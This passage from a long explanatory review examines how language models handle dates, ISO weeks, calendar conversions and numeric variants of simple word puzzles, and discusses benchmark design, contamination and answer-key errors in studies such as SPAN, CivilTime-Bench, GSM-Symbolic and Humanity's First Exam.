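| GPT-4o | Yao and colleagues | about 61% | about 25% (*k* = 8) | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 66.5% | 47.5% (*k* = 20) | 0.03% |
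| Kimi-K3 | Li and colleagues | 57.4% | 17.6% (*k* = 20) | below 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 51.7% | 10.9% (*k* = 20) | below 0.01% |

In 20 attempts at each task, Qwen3.8-27B always succeeded on about 11 per cent of the tasks, never succeeded on 10.6 per cent, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help with the mixed tasks but may not help where the model lacks a needed ability. For example, in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had three attempts at each task. It succeeded at least once on 54 per cent of the tasks in one group of 48, but on none in another group of 18.

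Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the system's success rate on a given task. A system that fails each task at random 3 per cent of the time scores about 0.88. A system scores 1 if it always fails the same 3 per cent of tasks and always passes the rest, or if it always fails every task.

When errors within a family of variants are not independent, the share of families that the system gets entirely right can be higher or lower than it would be with independent errors. Suppose that each family has 16 variants and that the system is right on 97 per cent of all variants. With independent errors, it would get every variant right in 61 per cent of families. If its errors fill a few whole families, the share rises to 97 per cent. If no family has more than one error, the share falls to 52 per cent, because 48 per cent of families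 (16 × 3 per cent) contain an error.

Dependence also affects how much evidence a test provides. Asking about 300 weeks four times each provides less evidence than asking about 1,200 weeks once each, so the rule of three should use 300 as the sample size. Li and colleagues account for this dependence in their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 attempts together.

### What can spoil the test

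The system may have seen the questions in training. Stojanovski and colleagues say that generating new instances removes this worry, but the calendar has only 146,097 dates. They also designed their question generators for training models, so a developer may have trained a system on the same template. A tester can keep the template private, compare accuracy on common and uncommon years, and include some questions with changed rules.

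The answer key may be wrong. Moffitt reports that nearly a third of BARC's generators produced incorrect results. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous tasks by running a model more than 40 times on each retail task and inspecting the tasks it rarely or never solved. This can uncover an answer key that rejects correct answers, but not one that accepts wrong answers, so some of the successes are worth checking too. For the calendar, the tester can write two programs that use different methods and compare their results for every date. Both should find 97 leap years and 71 long years in the cycle.

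A marking program may count a correct answer as a reasoning error if the format is wrong, such as when it expects "2026-W53" and the system replies "the last ISO week of 2026". During training, Stojanovski and colleagues gave models a separate, smaller reward for correct formatting, which they left out of their accuracy figures. A tester can likewise record answers the program can't read separately and ask again with a reminder of the format. Dates in the questions also need to be unambiguous, because 01/02/2027 is in January to an American and in February to most Europeans.

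Variants may be harder than the original question. "Which ISO week contains the day 100 days after 23 September 2026?" has the same answer as the question about 1 January 2027, but it requires an extra calculation. Stojanovski and colleagues found that models' accuracy often fell steeply on harder versions of the same kind of puzzle, so a wrong answer to an accidentally harder variant could look like a failure to generalise. Testers can check for this by asking for the extra calculation on its own. If the system can't work out which day is 100 days after 23 September, its answer to the longer question is weak evidence of how well it handles week numbers.

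Finally, it is hard to judge whether a score is low without results from people. Many people would struggle to reach 90 per cent accuracy on week numbers without a calendar, even though that score sounds poor for a computer. The tester should give people a sample of the same questions, with the same instructions and the same access to paper, calendars or software as the system.

### A complete test of the calendar

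Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model can place any date from Monday 3 January 2000 to Sunday 2 January 2400 in its ISO week. This period contains all 20,871 weeks of the cycle. The model has to give the ISO year, the week number and the weekday, without using a calendar or running code. The tester divides the weeks into four slices:

| Slice | Weeks in slice | Weeks tested | Dates from each week |
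|---|---|---|---|
| Week 53 | 71 | 71 | Monday and Sunday |
| Weeks 1 and 52 | 800 | 300 | Monday and Sunday |
| Weeks 2 to 51, 2000–2030 | 1,550 | 300 | one at random |
| Weeks 2 to 51, 2031–2399 | 18,450 | 300 | one at random |

The Monday of week 53 always falls in December and the Sunday in January, so the two dates cover both sides of New Year. The tester adds 28 February and 1 March in 2100, 2200 and 2300, which brings the total to 1,348 dates. Each date appears in four equally difficult wordings, for a total of 5,392 questions. Two independent programs supply the answers.

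A week counts as correct only if the model is right about every date tested in it, in all four wordings. The tester reports the accuracy on each of the four slices, the lowest of those four accuracies, and an estimate of overall coverage that weights each slice by its number of weeks. If an answer is still unreadable after one reminder about the format, the tester records it in a separate column. A group of people also answers a sample of the questions with pencil and paper.

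When the model misses a question, the tester repeats the question ten times. If the model gets most of the repeats wrong, it has a gap in its coverage. If it gets nearly all of them right, the miss was an occasional slip, which counts against its reliability. The tester also runs an automated search around every miss and the boundary dates. Finally, the tester asks 100 questions about eight-day weeks but leaves the results out of the coverage score because they concern a different task.

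In this test, the model counts as covering the domain if it gets all 71 long-year weeks and all six February and March dates right, makes no errors in the other three slices, and shows no repeatable failure in the search. By the rule of three, its error rate in each of those three slices is probably below 1 per cent. If it has no gaps but makes occasional slips, it covers the domain unreliably. A model that fails on every week 53 and nothing else does not cover the domain, even though it scores 99.66 per cent overall.

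## How well do AI systems handle arbitrary dates and weeks?

Language models get many date questions right, but they get some wrong even when the set of possible questions is very small. The sentence "Three days from Tuesday is ..." has only 49 versions if the number of days runs from one to seven. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on all 49. The Llama model got 86 per cent right, the Qwen model 77 per cent and the Mistral model 59 per cent.

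The researchers took the weekday each model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model could not count through the week first. Many other low scores on date questions come from models that had to answer immediately.

### Familiar and unfamiliar days

Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025), in *Lost in Time*, showed seven models pictures of full-year calendars and asked which weekday certain days fell on. They asked six questions about each of ten years, for a total of 60. Some questions were about well-known days such as New Year's Day and Christmas, and others were about less familiar dates such as 15 March or 21 November. The rest gave only a day's position in the year, such as the 100th or 153rd day.

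OpenAI's o1 got 80 per cent of the questions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came next with 46.7 per cent, followed by GPT-4o with 43.3 per cent and Gemini 2.0 with 31.7 per cent. Three small open models scored between 11.7 and 20 per cent, and guessing would get about 14 per cent.

Saxena and colleagues found that the stronger models did best on popular holidays, perhaps because they had memorised patterns from their training text. Accuracy was substantially lower on lesser-known dates and on days identified by number, such as the 153rd day of the year. For example, GPT-4o and Claude both correctly put New Year's Day 2025 on a Wednesday. The 100th day of that year was a Thursday, but GPT-4o answered Tuesday and Claude answered Monday.

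Getting from one of those questions to the other takes only a short calculation. The 100th day of the year comes 99 days, or 14 weeks and one day, after New Year's Day, so it always falls one weekday later. The 153rd day comes 152 days, or 21 weeks and five days, after New Year's Day, so it always falls five weekdays later, even in leap years. Because of this extra step, the lower scores on these questions may be due to weak arithmetic as well as unfamiliarity.

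Questions about dates such as 21 November are a fairer comparison, because the answer is in the picture, as it is for New Year's Day. In the published example, which asks about a date in 2020, only o1 correctly answered Saturday.

The test is small, and its instructions favoured o1. The researchers told every model to give only the day. This made the other models answer immediately, while o1 could still work through the problem before replying.

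### The Japanese calendar

A model may do each step of a task correctly and still fail to combine them. Sasaki and colleagues tested 11 models on the Japanese calendar, in which 2015 is Heisei 27 and 2025 is Reiwa 7. The Japanese-centred models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 converted years between the Japanese and Gregorian calendars almost perfectly.

The researchers then asked for the date ten years after a given one, always choosing dates so that the era changed in between. For example, ten years after 19 September Heisei 27 is 19 September Reiwa 7. A model could find this by converting Heisei 27 to 2015, adding ten, and converting 2025 to Reiwa 7.

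The same three steps work for every era, but the models' accuracy varied greatly. The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b scored 99 per cent on the 2019 change of era and 82 per cent on the 1989 change. All the Japanese-centred and English-centred models did badly on the 1912 and 1926 changes, and even DeepSeek V3 struggled with them. On the 2019 change, several models often kept counting in the old era and gave answers such as "Heisei 37", although Heisei ended in its 31st year.

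We would expect this from a patchwork that covers recent years more densely, and it fits the researchers' finding that accuracy was higher for eras whose years appear more often in the training text. But the prompts were unfinished sentences, so the models had to give the date immediately. They might have done better if they had first written down the Gregorian year.

Sasaki and colleagues also asked models for the birth years of Japanese people in both calendars. When a model gave the correct year in the Japanese calendar, some Japanese-centred models also gave the correct Gregorian year more than 80 per cent of the time, but others did so only about half the time. A model that reliably used its ability to convert years would have got nearly all of them right.

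### Conversion between calendars

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date ten days later in another. Others ask for the date of a festival a few years earlier or later. The researchers generated 1,780 questions for each 1 July at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2060, for a total of 37,380.

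Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged 34.5 per cent. None scored above 80 per cent on any of the 21 dates. The models usually wrote out some working, so having to answer at once does not fully explain the low scores.

Models were much less accurate on future dates than on past ones. The rules for converting a date in 2060 are no harder than those for 1960, but a model is much more likely to have read about dates in 1960. Most models also did better on festivals than on ordinary dates, by 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points.

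Every model was also more accurate when converting from a Gregorian date than when converting to one, by 17.5 points for DeepSeek V3. Miao and colleagues suspect this is because most text uses Gregorian dates as the starting point. A system using a complete table of matching dates would be equally accurate in both directions.

One flaw inflates the scores. Some questions asked whether two dates were the same, and the right answer was always yes, so a model that always agreed would have got them all right without knowing anything about calendars. Models scored 18.9 points higher on these questions on average, and Qwen 2.5 scored 37.1 points higher.

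### Clock changes, time zones and ISO weeks

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduced CivilTime-Bench, a test of the rules people use for everyday dates and times. Some questions involve clock changes. When the clocks go forward in spring, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m., and when they go back in autumn, the same clock time can occur twice. Others involve time zones that don't differ from universal time by a whole number of hours, such as Kathmandu's, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead. The test also covers working days, the international date line, phrases like "the Monday after next", and ISO weeks.

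The benchmark has two sets of test questions. Programs generated the first set of 10,000 from templates, along with 60,011 separate examples for training. Most of these use dates from 2024 to 2026. The second set, HumanTime-500, contains 500 questions in more natural and varied language, on topics such as meetings and billing deadlines. GPT-5 Pro wrote these questions, and three people checked them.

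The researchers tested five open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They also tested two small commercial models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on all of HumanTime-500 and on 1,000 generated questions. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the stored answer after the marking program had removed small formatting differences.

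With minimal instructions, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2 per cent on HumanTime-500 and Gemini scored 57.8 per cent. Four of the five open models scored between 10.2 and 28.0 per cent. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored zero because it often repeated the prompt instead of answering, so its score does not measure its knowledge of dates.

Detailed instructions about the answer format helped some models more than others. On the generated questions, they raised the share of Phi-4's answers in a valid format from 74.6 to 97.8 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 40.8 to 35.8 per cent, so most of its remaining errors were in the dates and times themselves.

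ISO weeks were especially difficult. Even with the detailed instructions, Gemma and Mistral got none of the generated ISO-week questions right, and Qwen got 13.6 per cent. The generator uses selected dates around New Year, such as 31 December 2020, which falls in week 53. The questions are therefore a good test of boundary cases, but they don't show how well the models would handle an ordinary week in June.

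### What fine-tuning on 60,011 examples achieved

The researchers then fine-tuned the five open models on the 60,011 generated examples. This greatly improved their scores on new questions from the same generators. The table compares the fine-tuned models with the same models without fine-tuning, prompted with detailed instructions either alone or with eight worked examples. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the researchers had no usable result.

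| Model | Generated questions, instructions only | Generated questions, fine-tuned | HumanTime-500, instructions only | HumanTime-500, eight examples | HumanTime-500, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8 | 86.6 | 28.8 | 42.2 | 39.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 81.4 | 20.8 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| Phi-4 | 35.8 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.4 | – | 13.2 | 51.8 | 41.6 |
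| Gemma-2-9B | 26.8 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 41.4 | – |

After fine-tuning, the three models with usable results on both sets scored between 36 and 47 points lower on HumanTime-500 than on the generated questions. The 500 questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since five of the seven models did better on them than on the generated questions before fine-tuning, when given only instructions. GPT-5-nano did slightly worse, with 73 per cent against 78 per cent.

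Only part of the benefit of fine-tuning carried over to the new wording. Compared with instructions alone, fine-tuning raised Llama's score by 55 points on the generated questions but by only 11 on HumanTime-500. Mistral gained 65 points on the generated questions and 24 on HumanTime-500, while Phi-4 gained 39 on the generated questions and lost 8 on HumanTime-500.

Eight examples in the prompt often worked as well as fine-tuning on 60,011. With the eight examples, Phi-4 and Qwen scored about ten points higher than their fine-tuned versions. Llama scored 2.6 points higher, which could easily be chance, and Mistral did better with fine-tuning. However, the eight examples always matched the type of question, which hinted at the kind of calculation needed. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* stresses the gains from fine-tuning over minimal instructions, but these gains look much less impressive when fine-tuning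 is compared with a good prompt.

Problems in the data could explain some of the drop:

- The stored answers to the generated ISO-week questions are labels such as 2020-W53, but HumanTime-500 stores dates for its 25 ISO-week questions. A fine-tuned model that has learned to give labels would get all 25 wrong.
- Another 25 questions in HumanTime-500 ask for the first day of a week under a particular convention. The 10,000 generated test questions include none of this type.
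- A clock time that occurs twice should have two different answers. In 964 of the 1,134 generated questions about such ambiguous times, the stored answer gives the same time twice. A model trained on similar answers might learn this mistake and lose marks on the 50 such questions in HumanTime-500.

Suppose these problems made the fine-tuned models get all 100 of these questions wrong. Llama's 198 correct answers would then come from the other 400, a score of 49.5 per cent. By the same calculation, Mistral would score 56.5 per cent and Phi-4 about 46 per cent. These scores are still 25 to 37 points below those on the generated questions, so the data problems can't explain most of the drop.

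Missing answers don't explain the drop either. The researchers counted these as wrong, and Mistral's fine-tuned version had no answer for 1,468 of the generated questions and 68 of those in HumanTime-500. Without them, it scores 95 per cent on the generated questions and 52 per cent on HumanTime-500, an even larger drop.

The change in wording is the most likely explanation. The fine-tuned models may have learned a patchwork that links phrases in the templates to particular calculations. Or they may have learned the calculations properly but have trouble finding the relevant date, time zone and instructions in a less predictable message, and so often apply the right rule to the wrong inputs.

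HumanTime-500 can't be used to tell which explanation is right because its questions aren't rewordings of the generated ones. A tester could take a generated question that the model gets right and reword it in natural language. If the model then fails, the tester could ask it to list the date and time zone before answering. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* defines a measure of how often a model's success changes with the wording, but treats it as optional and gives no results for it.

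The drop also shows very little about how well a model handles dates across the calendar, because both sets test mostly the same types of task and differ mainly in wording. A model could get every question right and still be unable to handle a date in 2287. To test that, the researchers would have to keep the wording the same and change the years.

### When a date comes in pieces

Some errors on date questions come from how the date is split up, not from calendar rules. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, parts of words or a few digits. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 20250312, which can become 202, 503 and 12. The middle piece contains the last digit of the year and the whole month, so the model has to put the date back together before it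 can use any calendar rule.

Bhatia and colleagues measured how badly a tokeniser breaks up a date with the formula

*F* = 0.10*s* + 0.10*d* + 0.05(*N* − *N*₀) + 0.30*θ*.

Here *s* is 1 if the tokeniser splits the day, month or year, and 0 if it doesn't. Similarly, *d* is 1 if it loses the separators between them. *N* is the number of tokens, *N*₀ is the number there would be if every part stayed whole, and *θ* measures how different the two sets of tokens are. A score of 0 means the date stays in its natural parts. The researchers chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that they haven't rigorously evaluated the measure.

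They compared these scores with models' accuracy on questions such as which team a footballer played for on a certain date. Across six models and four periods, accuracy tended to be lower for dates that were more broken up (a correlation of −0.61). GPT-4o-mini scored 70.5 per cent for dates from 2010 to 2025, 61.7 per cent for dates before 2000 and 58.2 per cent for dates after 2025.

This doesn't prove that the splitting caused the errors. Dates that are rare in ordinary text may be more likely to be split awkwardly, but models also have fewer chances to learn about them. Comparing date formats is more useful. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2 per cent with slashes between the day, month and year, and 61.2 per cent with no separators. Calendar rules can't explain that difference, although the format with slashes may also be more familiar.

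Splitting dates into pieces is unlikely to explain most errors in date arithmetic. Even the weakest models could tell whether two differently written dates were the same about 88 per cent of the time, so they could usually put the pieces together. But no model scored above 65 per cent on questions such as which date comes 10,000 days before another. Bhatia and colleagues tested open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Among the four small Qwen models whose workings they examined, the larger ones generally recognised matching dates earlier in processing.

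*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 20 models and five languages. It found that splitting was a serious problem in languages with little training text, such as Hausa, where one tokeniser cuts the month "Oktoba" into three pieces. In languages with plenty of text, including English, models often handled dates well even when the tokeniser split them into single digits. A tester can check for this problem by asking about the same date in several formats.

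### Time to reason

Comparing two tasks on the same dates suggests that models often recall weekdays instead of working them out. The traditional Chinese calendar gives every day one of 60 names, called its day pillar, in a repeating cycle. To find the name for any date, we can count the days between it and a date whose name we know, then divide by 60. The remainder is how far to move through the cycle. We can find a weekday the same way by dividing by 7.

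*Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026) tested models on the weekdays and day pillars of the same 100 dates. When they had to answer without reasoning first, models with at least 4 billion parameters got 34 to 84 per cent of the weekdays right, but no more than 4 per cent of the day pillars. If they were finding weekdays by counting, they should have been able to find many of the day pillars too, provided they knew the pillar for at least one date.

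Between 62 and 96 per cent of the wrong weekdays were only one day out, compared with 33 per cent for a random wrong answer. The researchers take these near misses, and the short answers, as signs of recall. The near misses are weak evidence on their own, because a model that counted correctly but forgot a leap day would also be one day out. The large gap between the two tasks is stronger evidence.

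Some models did much better when given time to reason. Qwen3.8-27B went from almost no correct day pillars to 86 per cent, and then to 92 per cent when the researchers let it write up to about 24,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 61 per cent and then 87 per cent.

The written reasoning shows why other models still failed. The older Qwen3 models gave a correct starting date and name in at most 1 per cent of their attempts, while the two Qwen3.8 models did so in at least 99 per cent. Qwen3.6 usually started from a wrong pair. With the longer limit, 39 per cent of its wrong answers matched a correct count from that wrong pair, compared with 6 per cent by chance. In those cases, learning one correct fact might fix its answers across the whole calendar.

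When the older models reasoned, they named a suitable formula for finding weekdays in at least 93 per cent of attempts. A wrong immediate answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has never learned the rule, because it may have learned it but need to write out the steps to apply it.

Reasoning doesn't eliminate errors, however. In Miao and colleagues' test of conversion between calendars, o1 averaged 59.3 per cent, getting about two questions in five wrong. The six other models averaged 34.5 per cent.

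### Running code

The simplest way to improve a model's answers to date questions is to let it use a program. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a function that converts dates between the six calendars and let it write and run code. It averaged 95.3 per cent on dates from 1960 to 2060. With web search instead, it averaged only 43.7 per cent, and on future dates it scored less than one point higher than with no help.

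The 95.3 per cent mostly shows that GPT-4o could turn a question into a short program. The program could use the same conversion function that the researchers used to produce the correct answers, so the model didn't need to know any rules for converting dates. Most of its few errors came from code that failed to run or contained small mistakes in logic.

To find out whether the model itself has learned a rule, a tester would have to remove its tools, or at least give it only a general programming language and check whether it can write the conversion rules.

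A model with tools can still fail if it doesn't use them. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a test environment with functions for adding days to a date, counting the days between two dates and finding a weekday. The easy questions involve dates within one month, while the hardest involve finding the weekday of an arbitrary date, such as 15 August 2027. A model that answers the easy questions from memory may also answer a harder one that way and get it wrong.

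### Newer models

Most of these results come from small or older models, and scores can change quickly. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model's accuracy rose from 13.3 per cent in September 2025 to 66.7 per cent a year later, compared with 89.1 per cent for people.

None of the calendar studies tested the leading models of late 2026. One of the newest they did test, Qwen3.8-27B, scored about 15 points lower than Claude Opus 5 on Li and colleagues' office tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 92 per cent on day pillars, which suggests that a stronger model with time to reason could do very well on ordinary weekdays and ISO weeks. But 100 dates are too few to show whether such a model would also get rare cases right, such as week 53 or the missing leap day in 2100.

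## Does solving one problem carry over to close variants of it?

A system that has learned a rule should be able to solve the same problem with different numbers. If it can find the ISO week of 1 January 2026, for example, it should also get 1 January 2027 right, because the Thursday rule works the same way for both. A patchwork may give the right answer for one date and not the other. Researchers have looked for this difference by changing small details in easy word problems and questions about pictures. Some models did almost as well on the changed questions, while others went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

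### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave language models a short puzzle about a family. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? Assuming all the children have the same parents, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has *M* sisters, the answer is always *M* + 1, and the number of brothers makes no difference. The obvious mistake is to forget Alice and answer *M*.

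The researchers wrote four versions:

| Alice's siblings, in the order stated | Right answer |
|---|---|
| 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

GPT-4 tried each version 60 times. It was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. The pattern was much the same whether the prompt asked it to think carefully and check its work or to give only the answer. Luck can't explain such a large gap, because a success rate measured over 60 attempts has a standard error of at most 6.5 percentage points.

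GPT-4 averaged 48 per cent over the four versions, Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent and GPT-4o 59 per cent. Most of the other models scored well below 40 per cent, and many never gave the right answer.

The test settings may have exaggerated the differences between versions. A model's temperature controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. The researchers set it to 0.1, which raises the odds between any two choices to the tenth power compared with a temperature of 1. Suppose a model picks its answer in a single step and would be right 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Its odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1 at 0.1, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. If changing the numbers in the problem lowers its accuracy at a temperature of 1 to 40 per cent, its accuracy at 0.1 falls to 2 per cent. However, the researchers found the same main pattern at other settings, and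 even a fall from 60 to 40 per cent would be strange for a problem that has not become harder.

The four versions differ in order as well as in their numbers, since two mention the brothers first and two the sisters. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had similar trouble with a second puzzle, in which the order never changed. In one version, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is again seven, Bob plus his six brothers. Changing only the numbers moved these models between fair success and almost total failure.

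### Checking for missing skills

A model might fail the puzzle because it can't add, or because it doesn't know that Alice is a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues tested this with three easier questions about the same kind of family:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" The answer is in the text, but the model has to know that sisters share their brothers.
- "How many siblings does Alice have?" The model has to add the two numbers.
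- "How many girls are there in total?" The model has to count Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters.

The question about girls is especially useful because it has the same answer as the original puzzle, *M* + 1, and uses the same numbers. Models that scored close to zero on the original did well on all three questions, and most of the differences in scores between versions disappeared. The models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to combine these steps to work out who the brother's sisters were.

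A general difficulty with longer problems would not explain why GPT-4 failed on one version of the puzzle and succeeded on another, because it would make every version harder. The three questions need fewer steps than the puzzle, so a model with that difficulty could still pass them.

### When a puzzle becomes familiar

The researchers released the original puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following month, got nearly every version right, even with Alice's name changed to Bob. It did much worse on the puzzle about Alice and Bob together, which the researchers had not yet released. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included the original puzzle. The timing makes this uncertain, because developers usually finish training a model some time before they release it.

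To show that such a leak could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples made from the original template. The model went from almost always wrong to almost always right on most versions, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. It still did badly on the puzzle about both of them.

This shows that a model can learn to handle new names and still fail when the same sum appears in a slightly different family. A tester who used only the original template would have concluded that fine-tuning had fixed the problem. The result doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen the puzzle.

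### Models that reason first

Models trained to write out long reasoning before answering did much better. To reduce the risk of leaks, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on newer puzzles. In one, Alice has male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters. They are all friends with each other and no one else, and the model has to say how many female friends one of the men has.

The table compares some of the models' scores on this puzzle with their scores on MATH-500, a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems.

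| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 got some versions of the friends puzzle right much more often than others, as GPT-4 had with the family puzzle. By contrast, the distilled Qwen model scored 0.3 per cent, so it failed on all six versions, as would a model that left out Alice every time.

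Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged more than 70 per cent across the friends puzzle and two harder ones, with much smaller differences between versions. The researchers can't rule out that these models had seen similar puzzles in training. They also found a weakness in o1-preview on a puzzle about two groups of colleagues, where only one number changes. The model was right less than 60 per cent of the time with one number and more than 80 per cent with another. The researchers tested each version at least 30 times. If they tested each only 30 times, a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst of six versions could easily be chance.

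The newest models in the study date from 2025. The results show that reasoning models had already become much better at such puzzles by then, but the study didn't measure how often the models of late 2026 fail on them.

### GSM-Symbolic

The Alice study used a few puzzles that its authors wrote. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The researchers turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

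Every set required the same steps, but the models' scores varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. Most models did better on the original 100 questions than on the new ones, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals may have been in the training data.

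They went on to argue that language models of the time could not reason logically and were instead copying steps from their training data. The variation between sets is weak evidence for this, because chance alone would produce a lot of it. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting any question right. Its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores differ by about 4.5 standard deviations on average, which is 18 points. The gap would be smaller if some templates were easier than others. For example, if the model were always right on half of them and right 60 per cent of the time on the rest, we would expect a gap of about 16 points. The gaps for Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini are no larger than this. They show that the models made mistakes, which their average scores already showed.

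The lower scores on new questions are better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new sets. If each model were equally likely to score above or below that centre, the chance of at least 21 scoring above it would be less than one in 2,000. But this calculation treats the models as independent, even though they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than typical ones from the same templates, most models would do better on them even if they had never seen them.

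The drop was also far from universal. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe it as negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. If scores fell because the original questions were easier, Llama3-8B's score should have fallen too, so its result slightly favours the idea that other models had seen the original questions. Nezhurina and colleagues also object that GSM-Symbolic provides no conclusive evidence that strong models break down on simple problems. GPT-4o handled new numbers in ordinary school questions but failed on some versions of the Alice puzzle, so doing well on one set of templates didn't guarantee doing well on another.

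### Irrelevant facts and altered rules

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that performance dropped much more, by up to 65 per cent, when they added a fact that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a question asking which week a meeting starts in might mention that the meeting lasts three days.

School questions rarely include numbers that pupils don't need, so a model might reasonably learn to use every number it sees. The researchers offer a similar explanation. They tried to correct the habit by putting worked examples with irrelevant facts in the prompt, but the models still struggled. However, adding a fact is a bigger change than swapping one number for another, because the model now has to identify what to leave out. A failure on the longer question therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised the answer to the shorter one.

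They also added steps that did matter to the questions, and scores fell as the number of steps rose. We would expect this even from a system that uses a sound rule but sometimes slips, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 study by Wu, Qiu and colleagues, tested language models on tasks with altered rules, not just altered details. Nezhurina and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which models' reasoning broke down.

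Addition in base nine is a simple example of an altered rule. To add 27 and 35, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones. We write down 3 and carry 1, then add 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 6, so the answer is 63. A model that gives 62 has added in base ten. Before concluding that it can't adapt the procedure, a tester should check that it understands the notation, for example by asking which number comes after 8 in base nine (10). This check has the same purpose as the easier questions about Alice's family.

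### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested much newer models. Their benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, came out on 24 November 2026 and has 544 easy prompts, some with pictures and some with only text. They cover 20 basic abilities, such as counting objects, following instructions and doing simple arithmetic. In one prompt, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

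The prompts form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but not its logic. The researchers tested 18 models without web search or code.

The five best models got between 96 and 98 per cent of single answers right, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter family score. A family of variants counts only if the model gets all four prompts right on all four attempts at each, so one mistake in 16 answers is enough to fail.

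GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 73.7 per cent. With only 136 families, the margin of error for a score like Astra's is roughly 4 or 5 points either way. The weakest model scored 18.6 per cent, although it solved at least 98.5 per cent of the families at least once.

The researchers sampled each prompt six times but scored sets of four attempts. They build on Yao and colleagues' pass^k, so the score is presumably an average over the possible sets of four. That would explain why 92.4 per cent of 136 families isn't a whole number. Under the pass^k formula, one wrong answer among a prompt's six samples lowers its score to one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer.

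The best model made at least one mistake in nearly 8 per cent of families, which Faisal describes as failing nearly 8 per cent of the time. But Astra got 97.8 per cent of individual answers right, so someone asking it one of these questions would get a wrong answer about 2 per cent of the time.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues wrote the seed questions in May and June 2026 and tried each one four times on five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once, so the seeds aren't a random sample of easy questions. They also required that people could solve each question without special knowledge and that a failure would look absurd.

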